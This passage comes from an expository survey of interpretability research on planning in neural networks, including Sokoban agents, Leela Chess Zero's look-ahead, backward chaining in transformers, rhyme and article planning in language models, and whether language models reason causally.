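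The network also reasons backward in a fairly literal sense, because each step of the chain from the target finds a push that would produce the position already in the plan, as goal regression does. But goal regression also adds everything else the action requires. To push the box down from d2, the player has to get to d1, and the backward chain for the box doesn't include this condition. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the decoded route led a box up through a corridor even though the player couldn't get underneath it. The route changed over the next few steps, so the network takes such conditions into account, but the extension kernels alone don't explain how.

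This is far from a general causal graph. The encoded relations link only neighbouring squares and cover only the moves of one game. The architecture applies the same kernels to every square, so the network didn't have to learn that pushing works the same way everywhere. Neither group found a separate graph, with nodes for things such as boxes, walls and the player, that the network could use to answer other questions.

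Changing the level during play shows how the network responds to new facts, though not to new rules. In the examples Bush and colleagues give, the network found another route when they added a wall across a planned one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in some levels but not in others. It also formed routes between boxes and targets when there was no player on the board to push the boxes. This suggests the planning process connects boxes to targets whenever it detects them, whether or not the plan can be carried out.

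The mechanism doesn't seem to depend on a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more copies of the network, and most of them also had the same pattern of competition. Bush and colleagues found signs of a similar process in a network without recurrent layers, and have preliminary results from Mini PacMan, another game on a grid. We don't yet know whether networks with other designs learn anything similar in less grid-like environments.

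### How much the plan explains

When the player pushes a box right, a researcher can explain the move by saying that the network has stored "right" at the box's square, as the start of a route to a particular target. Unlike the explanations that Madumal and colleagues produced from a hand-drawn graph, this one depends on the network's activations, so we can test it by changing them. In a sample of 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels for boxes and the player, and could redirect the player 88.1% of the time. This measure is generous because it counts a success if any alternative direction worked. Editing only the player's channels worked 53.2% of the time, partly because those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

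The plan is less informative about why the network chose one route over another. The network tends to choose whichever route connects first with a strong activation, even if that route is longer. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. Short routes usually connect first, so the network normally appears to prefer them, as might be expected when each step reduces its reward. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes which route it chooses, for no reason that the researchers can identify.

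Researchers also disagree about whether this amounts to comparing plans. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigns values to several plans and picks the best, but reported low confidence in this negative result. The 2025 study argues that the path activations work like values, because targets strengthen a route, obstacles weaken it and the network chooses the stronger route. On either view, the network can reject a route, but the evidence doesn't show that it calculates how much reward each route would bring.

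The network also seems to store a map of pushes without their order. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the player's move one to ten steps ahead, which did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. When several boxes have routes, the map doesn't show which box the player will push next. The player sometimes starts with one box, moves another and then returns to the first, and the known mechanism doesn't explain when the player switches.

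Finally, some moves aren't part of any route. Early in a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which lowers its reward and changes nothing on the board. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plans were less accurate when these circles began than at comparable moments (an F1 score of 51% compared with 68%), and that the plans improved faster during the circles. Making the network stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The circles therefore mostly give the network time to finish its plan. To explain such a move, a researcher has to look at how complete the plan is, because none of the planned pushes requires the circle.

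## A chess network whose look-ahead does not always decide the move

The Sokoban network usually follows the plan in its activations. A chess network can work out a winning line and then play something else.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine with two parts. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The research below concerns the network on its own, mainly its policy network, which gives every legal move in a position a probability in one pass. The policy network plays well even without search. A bot using only a slightly smaller version of it reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

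The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered from 0 to 14. It treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item, like a word in a sentence. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. The network scores a move from the final activations at two squares, where the piece starts and where it lands (the target square). It learned in training to predict the results of the engine's searches, and looking ahead by itself would help it do that.

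### Signs of the next move but one

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for evidence of look-ahead in positions where a player would need it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, those that Leela couldn't, and those where the opponent's reply wasn't fairly obvious, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

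If Leela looks ahead here, its activations at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding a pawn. They chose changes that made Leela less likely to play the winning move but hardly affected the small network. They then patched activations from the altered position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time.

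In early layers, the square that differed between the two boards mattered most, and in late layers the target of the first move did. In the layers between, the target of the follow-up move (h4 in the example) had a large effect. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would lower 50% to only 37%.

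The shift from h4 to g6 happens partly through one attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, and one of them carries information from the follow-up's target to the first move's target. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

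A probe could also read the follow-up from the activations. It found the right target square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% when the researchers trained it on a copy of Leela with random weights.

These results come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The figure for the original puzzles is 47%. Most of the effects were weaker when the two squares differed.

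### Longer lines and different mechanisms

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to moves after the follow-up, which is the third move of a line, counting both players' moves. The fifth move's target square also affected Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle. The seventh move's target square had only a small effect, and a probe for it did little better on Leela than on a network with random weights.

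The mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. The attention head L12H12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square of the first move and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in lines that didn't. An explanation based on L12H12 therefore fits some of Leela's moves much better than others.

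Cruz also found about 600 puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the follow-up square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines. But L12H12 also passed information back along the winning line in puzzles where Leela preferred a different move, so its activity didn't guarantee that Leela would play that line. Cruz concedes that none of this evidence can distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

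### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues left out the puzzles that Leela fails. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) examined these failures with the logit lens, which shows the move Leela would play if it stopped at a chosen layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and used the network's normal output stage to turn what remained into move probabilities. The readings seem meaningful, because the moves get better with depth. In a tournament between the layers, layer 13 had a rating of 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

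In many puzzles, the right move led at some layer and then lost its lead. One example is a checkmate in two that begins with a queen sacrifice on f1:

| Read after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 5.8% | 37.0% |

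Look-ahead is unlikely to explain the early probabilities. At layer 0, three other queen captures also had probabilities above 10%, so the network probably favoured captures in general. By layer 12, which contains L12H12, the winning capture was far more probable than the others. The last two layers then reversed the result.

Leela also has a value head, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing, and it can detect the win once the move is on the board. It put the chance of winning at 99.8% for the position after the queen takes on f1, and the chance of losing at 98.9% for the position after the queen goes to c8.

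Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. They included only those where Leela found the rest of the solution once it was given the correct first move and the reply. In 87.3% of them the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether Leela's look-ahead had failed in these positions. Patching again had a large effect at the follow-up's target square in the middle and later layers, and cutting the same attention weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the queen sacrifice, the cut lowered the final probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still supported that move, but not strongly enough for Leela to play it.

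They also compared the forgotten puzzles with 23,601 that Leela solves:

| Measure | Solved | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy of a probe for the follow-up | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the right move after layer 13 | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the right move in the final output | 80% | 16% |
| Average probability of the right move in the training target | 95% | 93% |

Some of the contrast in the final output comes from sorting the puzzles by Leela's final answer. The lower probe accuracy also suggests that look-ahead may be somewhat weaker in the forgotten puzzles. But it is still present, and the last layer counteracts its result.

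Leela's wrong moves in these positions are unlikely to come from errors in the search results it learned to copy. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on every puzzle and found that it would almost always have taught the network the right move. Such positions are probably so rare in ordinary games that Leela never trained on them.

### A preference for safe play

To find out what overrides the solution, the researchers measured how much each layer favours certain features of a position, such as the safety of the player's own king. They took their definitions of these features from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose evaluation people wrote by hand. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

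Δc = Σₘ π(m) × [c(after move m) − c(now)]

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m. If a layer gives 70% to a move that makes the king safer by 20 points and 30% to one that makes it less safe by 10, its preference for king safety is 14 − 3 = 11. In ordinary games, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

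The researchers then steered Leela against this tendency. They computed the direction in its activations that makes it more likely to choose moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and subtracted it at layer 13. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Subtracting random directions helped much less.

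This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but steering may do more than recover solutions Leela had found at earlier layers. With steering, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it hadn't solved at any layer. Steering might just make Leela more aggressive, which helps with puzzles. In 98.3% of the forgotten ones, the right first move is a check, a capture or a sacrifice.

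Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection. Features that mark such moves more clearly did tend to work better for steering, but three of the four safety features worked better than this relationship predicts. The researchers also steered Leela at layer 2, long before the solution disappears. In the forgotten puzzles this recovered, about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, as we would expect if steering mainly weakens the override. They don't know how the network implements the preference.

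The preference makes sense in most games because sacrifices usually lose. The final layer that discards these solutions also accounts for the jump of about 600 rating points in the tournament.

### Testing a single decision

Leela moved its queen to c8 even though its look-ahead favoured f1. A researcher who found the checkmate in Leela's activations might therefore be wrong to assume that it contributed to the move. A better explanation has to account for why Leela chose c8 over f1, and the best current candidate is the preference for safety.

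The same caution applies when Leela gets a puzzle right. It might sacrifice the knight on g6 because the rook can then give checkmate, or because the position resembles others where that sacrifice worked, even though Leela also looks ahead. We can't tell which happened from average effects over thousands of puzzles. We need to intervene on the look-ahead in that position and see whether the chosen move changes, since an intervention may make a move less likely while Leela still ranks it first.

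Sandmann and colleagues came close to such a test. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead at work and the right move still led after layer 13. They then cut attention weights and counted how often the right move lost its lead:

| Weights set to zero | Right move loses its lead |
|---|---|
| Look-ahead weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
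| Look-ahead weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Strongest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

If a cut changes the network's top move, we have evidence that the original move needed the look-ahead to rank first in that position, though the control cuts show that any disturbance can sometimes change the top move when its lead is narrow. We learn less when the top move stays the same, because the second head partly backs up the first and the information may have other routes as well. The researchers therefore treat these figures as lower bounds.

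A stricter test would change what the look-ahead predicts instead of deleting it. In the knight puzzle, a researcher could edit the activations to represent the rook as unable to reach h4. If Leela chose the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it should now play whichever move is best without that checkmate. In a position where the same sacrifice fails, editing the activations to represent a false checkmate should make Leela play the sacrifice. The researcher would also have to check that unrelated edits of the same size don't have these effects.

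For a forgotten puzzle, a useful experiment is to steer Leela both with and without its look-ahead. If steering makes Leela take on f1, but only when the look-ahead is intact, then the look-ahead supplied the move and the preference for safety had kept Leela from playing it. If Leela takes on f1 even with the look-ahead disabled, steering has probably just made it more likely to capture.

### Future moves and the reasons for them

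Even if Leela plays the knight to g6 because its activations represent the rook's later move to h4, it may not represent why that move works. Black's pawn has to take the knight, which moves the pawn off the h-file and lets the rook give checkmate. A causal graph of this line would have an arrow from the knight sacrifice to the capture and another from the capture to the checkmate, but a memorised pattern could contain all three moves without either arrow.

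Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect, even when it differed from the first move's square. This is surprising because the reply is the middle link. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. Cruz trained probes that could read the replies from the activations, but the role of this information is unclear.

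Some of Leela's attention heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart, and these heads provide better evidence that Leela represents consequences. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. This reduced the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela therefore seems to use something like a rule for what a rook, for example, could do from its future square. This rule resembles the Sokoban network's kernels, which encode where a push moves a box, but it covers only one step of the line.

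Testing for the arrow from the reply to the follow-up would require positions with two plausible replies that call for different follow-ups. A researcher could then edit the activations to replace one reply with the other. If the follow-up changed to match, that would mean Leela represents it as depending on the reply. If it stayed the same, Leela may have stored the moves as a fixed sequence. The existing puzzle sets don't suit this test well because the researchers chose lines with one clearly expected reply.

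## Transformers that work back from an end point

In chess, it is hard to tell whether a network links the moves of a line or only stores them together. This is easier to tell when the prompt lists every link. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through trees. A tree is a graph in which one node, the root, has no parent and every other node has exactly one parent.

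Each tree had 16 nodes, and each node had at most two children. The prompt listed the edges in a shuffled order, followed by a goal (a node without children) and the root. The network then had to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. The network had six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the full correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

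Working forward is difficult because a node can have two children, only one of which leads to the goal. Working back from the goal avoids this choice because every node has only one parent. The network works backward internally, although it outputs the path in the forward direction.

### One edge per layer

Take a small tree with the edges 1 → 5, 1 → 3, 3 → 6, 3 → 8, 8 → 2 and 8 → 7. The root is 1 and the goal is 7. In simplified form, the network chooses the node after 1 like this:

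| Layer | What the attention head does | Node it adds at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each parent to its child's position, and the goal to the final position | 7 |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends in 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends in 8 | 3 |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends in 3 | 1 |

The chain has now reached the current position, so the network outputs node 3, which is just below it. Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree "deduction heads". The first layer only prepares the edges, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, which is five for a six-layer network.

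A probe supports the account of the first layer. At the child's position, it could read both ends of the edge perfectly after that layer, but hardly at all before it. To test the climbing, the researchers used a method called causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 supplies only the node two edges above the goal, then its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node, however much they differ otherwise. The researchers swapped the outputs between such trees and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

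share recovered = (loss after the swap − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

Loss measures prediction error. For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 100%. Causal scrubbing checks that a swap leaves the output unchanged when the hypothesis implies that it should, whereas the interchange interventions used in causal abstraction often check that a swap changes the output as predicted.

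On longer paths, the first four layers still worked back from the goal, but the last two did not. Swapping the outputs of those two layers as if they were deduction heads made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. The network had two other methods for long paths.

The network handles longer paths partly by building several chains at once. Some positions in the prompt, such as those of commas, contain nothing the task needs. The network copies other nodes of the tree to these positions and climbs from those nodes too. If the final position holds a chain from the goal up to node B, and a helper position holds a chain from B up to A, the network can join them and climb several edges in one step. Replacing the helper positions' activations with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths.

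The other method is a guess, in which the last two layers make the model more likely to choose children of the current node that have children themselves. When the goal is still far away, the next node can't be a dead end, so this rules out some wrong answers without finding the whole route.

### A procedure without a stored graph

The network's weights contain a general procedure for moving up a tree, and the network reads each particular tree from the prompt, much as Stone's planner receives its theory of what actions cause. An arrow from 8 to 7 means only that the prompt lists that pair. If the arrows stood for actions that lead from one situation to another, the same procedure would be a simple form of goal regression, limited to cases where only one action leads to each situation, so the planner never has to choose between ways of reaching a goal.

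The task also simplified the lookup by giving each node one symbol as a parent and another as a child. Brinkmann and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to prompts that list the edges from the bottom of the tree upward.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that ordinary training can produce this kind of chaining. Their transformer has only one layer, so it writes down each node before looking for the next. To find a parent, it compares the current node with the child in every edge. Ideally, a match gets an attention score of α and everything else gets 0. If there are N other entries, the share of attention on the right edge is

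e^α / (e^α + N)

With 15 other entries and α = 10, this is 99.9%. The proof shows that gradient descent moves the weights towards this pattern and that the trained network also works on unseen trees. The network needs two heads to output the path from root to goal. One finds the next node, and the other detects that the chain has reached the root and switches to writing the path in reverse.

Yang and colleagues' network learns from examples that show the backward path. The proof therefore explains how a network can learn backward chaining from demonstrations, but not why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to do it without writing out the backward path, from examples that showed only the forward path.

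Transformers show signs of similar behaviour in less tidy graphs. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained larger transformers to connect a fixed start to a fixed goal, with two correct routes and a decoy. They measured how much information the activations before the first output shared with each later decision. On short routes, these activations shared more information with the second node after the start than with the first, as they would if the network worked back from the goal. The activations also shared more information with the correct route the network didn't take than with the decoy. When the same kind of network learned an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth within ten symbols.

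This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the swaps because it is only correlational. The node next to the goal might just be easier to predict, and the researchers don't treat shared information as a direct measure of planning.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A rhyming couplet sets an end point, although, like other ordinary text, it doesn't come with a list of edges. A model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

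In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku can work back from a planned rhyme when it writes poetry. They used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates parts of the model with units called features, each of which ideally responds to one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase "like a starving" fits "rabbit" but not "habit", so changing the planned word also changed the words before it.

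They also suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", one position at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeats their two possible explanations, that the transcoder missed some features or that the model doesn't always plan. Outside researchers can't test these explanations because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

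### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned this example into a definition. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to produce that word more than one step later.
- *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

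A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The choice between "a" and "an" before a noun like "accountant" is a better test, because the model has to write the article before the noun that determines it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on such sentences. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an", and those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes did. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

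Failing to find the noun explains only part of the smaller models' errors. In a related task, the prompt stated that there were five dogs and that four had left, and the model had to continue "Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

Removing or amplifying the features for the planned noun changed how likely the models were to write "an", but had little effect on sentences that needed "a", which the models tend to write by default. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the features affect the article simply because, for example, the feature for "accountant" resembles the output for "an". They repeated the edits while holding all other features at their original values, so that a change could affect the output only directly. Setting the features to zero then did less harm, and multiplying them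 hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features that favour "a" or "an".

### Couplets in Qwen-3

The article is only one word away from the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen tested planning over a longer distance by giving the models 985 first lines of couplets. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The rhyme appeared to have little influence on most of the second line. Features that detect when a line is about to end then made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match.

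The researchers then suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for a different sound. The largest model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The edit also changed other words in the line.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether those changes prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the edited and the original second lines, then asked the model to complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It succeeded about equally often with both. The changes had not made the new rhyme easier to reach, so Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning.

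There were exceptions over short distances. In a minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features during children's stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream".

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, it still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

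### Does almost every model plan, or almost none?

Two other studies seem to contradict each other. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found a plan at the line break in only one.

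Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activations over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single position. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

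In a test for backward planning, each model had to complete its own second line with the last word removed and the first line hidden. In all 23 models, the new ending matched the original rhyme more often than chance. When the line had been steered toward a new rhyme, the ending matched that rhyme about as often. This suggests that the planned rhyme had influenced the earlier words in the line.

Ma and Rui used activation patching at a single position. They took the new activations from a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" in place of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with that word. The table shows the results for some of the larger models when they patched all layers at once:

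| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair, but the contrast between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is large. Probes at the line break could detect the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, so the information was present even in models that didn't use it.

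In Gemma-3 27B, patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, they got the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they replaced everything at the line break in the best single layer.

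### Where the studies disagree

Ma and Rui repeated their test on the largest model of each family with steering vectors like those of Maar and colleagues and got the same pattern, so the choice of patching or steering doesn't explain the contradiction. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The two teams agree about where they can change the rhyme but draw different conclusions from it.

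Steering at the last word shows what the rhyme depends on, but not when the model chooses it. Maar and colleagues count an effect there as forward planning, but a model that improvises will also look back at "wing" when it produces the rhyme, so altering the activations there will make it produce the wrong sound.

Ma and Rui's test has the opposite weakness, because it could miss a plan. A transformer can attend to any earlier position, so it could form a plan at the last word before the line break and read it from there later. They also counted only the final rhymes and didn't check whether the words before them had changed to fit. Their result is good evidence that most of these models don't keep a plan at the line break itself, which Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do, but it doesn't rule out planning elsewhere.

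It is harder to resolve the disagreement over whether the words in between prepare for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that they do, while Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of it, though both groups tested Qwen-3 models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model strongly towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could have hidden a small benefit from the earlier words. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive because it removes the steering and the first line. But a shared theme could also produce their result. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the second line is likely to be about darkness or light even if the model hasn't chosen an ending. The steering vectors might carry such themes too, since they are averages over lines that end in similar words.

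Both results would be consistent with a small amount of preparation near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's exceptions were short phrases. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward, which mostly affected word choice towards the end of the line.

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Claude result in open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting the word "around" at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but hardly affected the rhyme. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", still rhymed with "about", as the original poem required. Because the transcoder features used in this test might have failed to capture a plan, Jacopin also replaced the entire activation at the line break with one from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The rhyme changed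 in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Jacopin describes the Claude result as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably much larger than these models, and planning may need a larger model. But size can't fully explain plans at the line break, because Gemma2 9B responds to steering there and Llama-3 70B doesn't.

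### Articles in small models

The evidence of backward planning is stronger for articles than for rhymes. Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "eye" and "heart" at the end of a question, and in all 23 models the balance between "an" and "a" shifted toward the article that fit the new answer. But every question whose answer was "eye" also called for "an", so the steering vector may have changed the article directly.

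Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, avoided this problem by starting from the nouns. They studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, which represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. They looked for a direction in the embeddings that separates words that start with a vowel sound from other words. They fitted it to words such as "apple" and "banana", whose spelling matches their sound, and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified 129 of the 132 exceptions correctly.

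They then made up new words by generating random embeddings, and had the models translate Chinese sentences containing them. Moving a made-up word along the sound direction shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". The models had never seen these words, so they couldn't have memorised the right article for each.

The model chooses the article before it writes the noun, so Kim and Lee fitted a linear map from the activations when it chooses the article to those one step later, when it predicts the noun. In the best layers, the correct noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. They then used the map in reverse to find the sound direction in the earlier activations. Changing the activations along that direction switched the article in 84–90% of cases in each model's best layer.

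Kim and Lee's result can be reconciled with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small models never write "an", because Kim and Lee used only sentences in which the model already predicted both the article and the noun correctly. Small models can have the mechanism and still write "a" when they predict the noun too weakly. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's observation that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had far fewer active features for the planned noun when they got "an" wrong.

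### Word order or cause and effect

In these experiments, the expected noun is a cause of the article within the network's computation, since changing the expected noun changes the article. But the network's graph isn't a graph of the world. The network can produce "an" using only the rule that "an" comes before vowel sounds, which it can learn from undisturbed text. It could choose the noun first and then the article, or the article first and then a matching noun, and the text would have the same statistics. As with the pressure and the barometer, the statistics don't determine the direction of the arrow. A writer who chooses both words doesn't need to know the direction, although a gardener who might push the barometer's needle does.

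The dogs example combines both kinds of knowledge. The model has to work out from the situation in the text that one dog remains, but the step back from "1" to "is" relies on grammar. The step from "rabbit" to "like a starving" may draw on knowledge about rabbits as well as familiar phrases, and the experiment can't separate the two. By contrast, the Sokoban network's kernels encode what a push does to a box.

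The language models also seem to lack a single mechanism for working backward. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and couplets. In Gemma2 9B, the heads that carry rhymes contributed little when the model answered questions. A causal graph should be more reusable, because the same arrows can apply to many goals.

None of these studies tested whether a planned outcome makes a language model choose an action that would cause it. A researcher could ask a model to write a story that ends with wet soil and look for a representation of that ending before the model writes what the gardener does. Changing the planned ending to a low barometer reading should then change the action from turning on the sprinkler to pushing the needle down. If the model relied on the correlation between low readings and wet soil, it might also have the gardener push the needle down to wet the soil.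 But sprinklers and wet soil often appear together in text, so a better test would use an invented machine. The prompt would describe how the machine's parts affect one another, and the model would have to work back through parts it had not seen in training.

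## What language models say about causes and about their own reasons

Researchers can also ask a language model which of two things causes the other, or why it gave a particular answer. A correct reply might come from a causal graph inside the model, or it might repeat what people have written about causes and reasons.

### Causal facts learned from text

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 answered about 97% of them correctly without seeing any measurements, and beat statistical methods that used the data.

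Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, offered an explanation of such successes that doesn't involve causal reasoning. They define a "meta SCM" as an SCM whose variables encode causal facts about other SCMs. For example, people who know that air pressure moves barometers write this down, and a network that learns their sentences can state the arrow L → B without any weather data. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models succeed at causal inference only where their training text contained such facts. They conclude that the models recite causal knowledge like parrots and "cannot be causal".

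The conjecture could explain how models name causes, since they could repeat from textbooks that temperature falls with altitude. But the source of a fact doesn't limit its use. A gardener who has only read that air pressure moves a barometer's needle still has a good reason not to push the needle to change the weather. The conjecture is easier to test by its prediction that models should fail when they have to combine causal facts in ways that nobody has written down.

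*Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026), a philosophical paper, argues that language models learn causal structure by a version of the experimental method. An experimenter changes one circumstance and checks whether the result changes. Training text contains many similar passages with different words, so a network can learn which words affect what comes next. For example, in a sentence about translation, both "dog" and "German" matter for predicting "Hund". Pietsch holds that the structure learned this way represents relationships in the world if the text is well chosen.

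This may explain how a network learns which words are relevant, but relevance doesn't determine which way a causal arrow points. Pietsch notes that the method works only if all other relevant circumstances stay the same. In weather reports they don't, because air pressure changes along with the barometer reading.

### Two tests of causal reasoning

CLadder, a benchmark released in 2023, tests whether models can work out the answers to causal questions from a description. A program chooses a causal graph and some probabilities, puts them into words and adds a yes-or-no question from one of Pearl's three levels. A simple item might describe a world where smoking affects tar deposits, tar deposits affect lung cancer, and 30% of non-smokers and 60% of smokers have lung cancer. The question would be whether smoking will increase the chance of lung cancer, and the correct answer would be yes. In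 other versions, the numbers contradict common sense or nonsense words replace the familiar ones.

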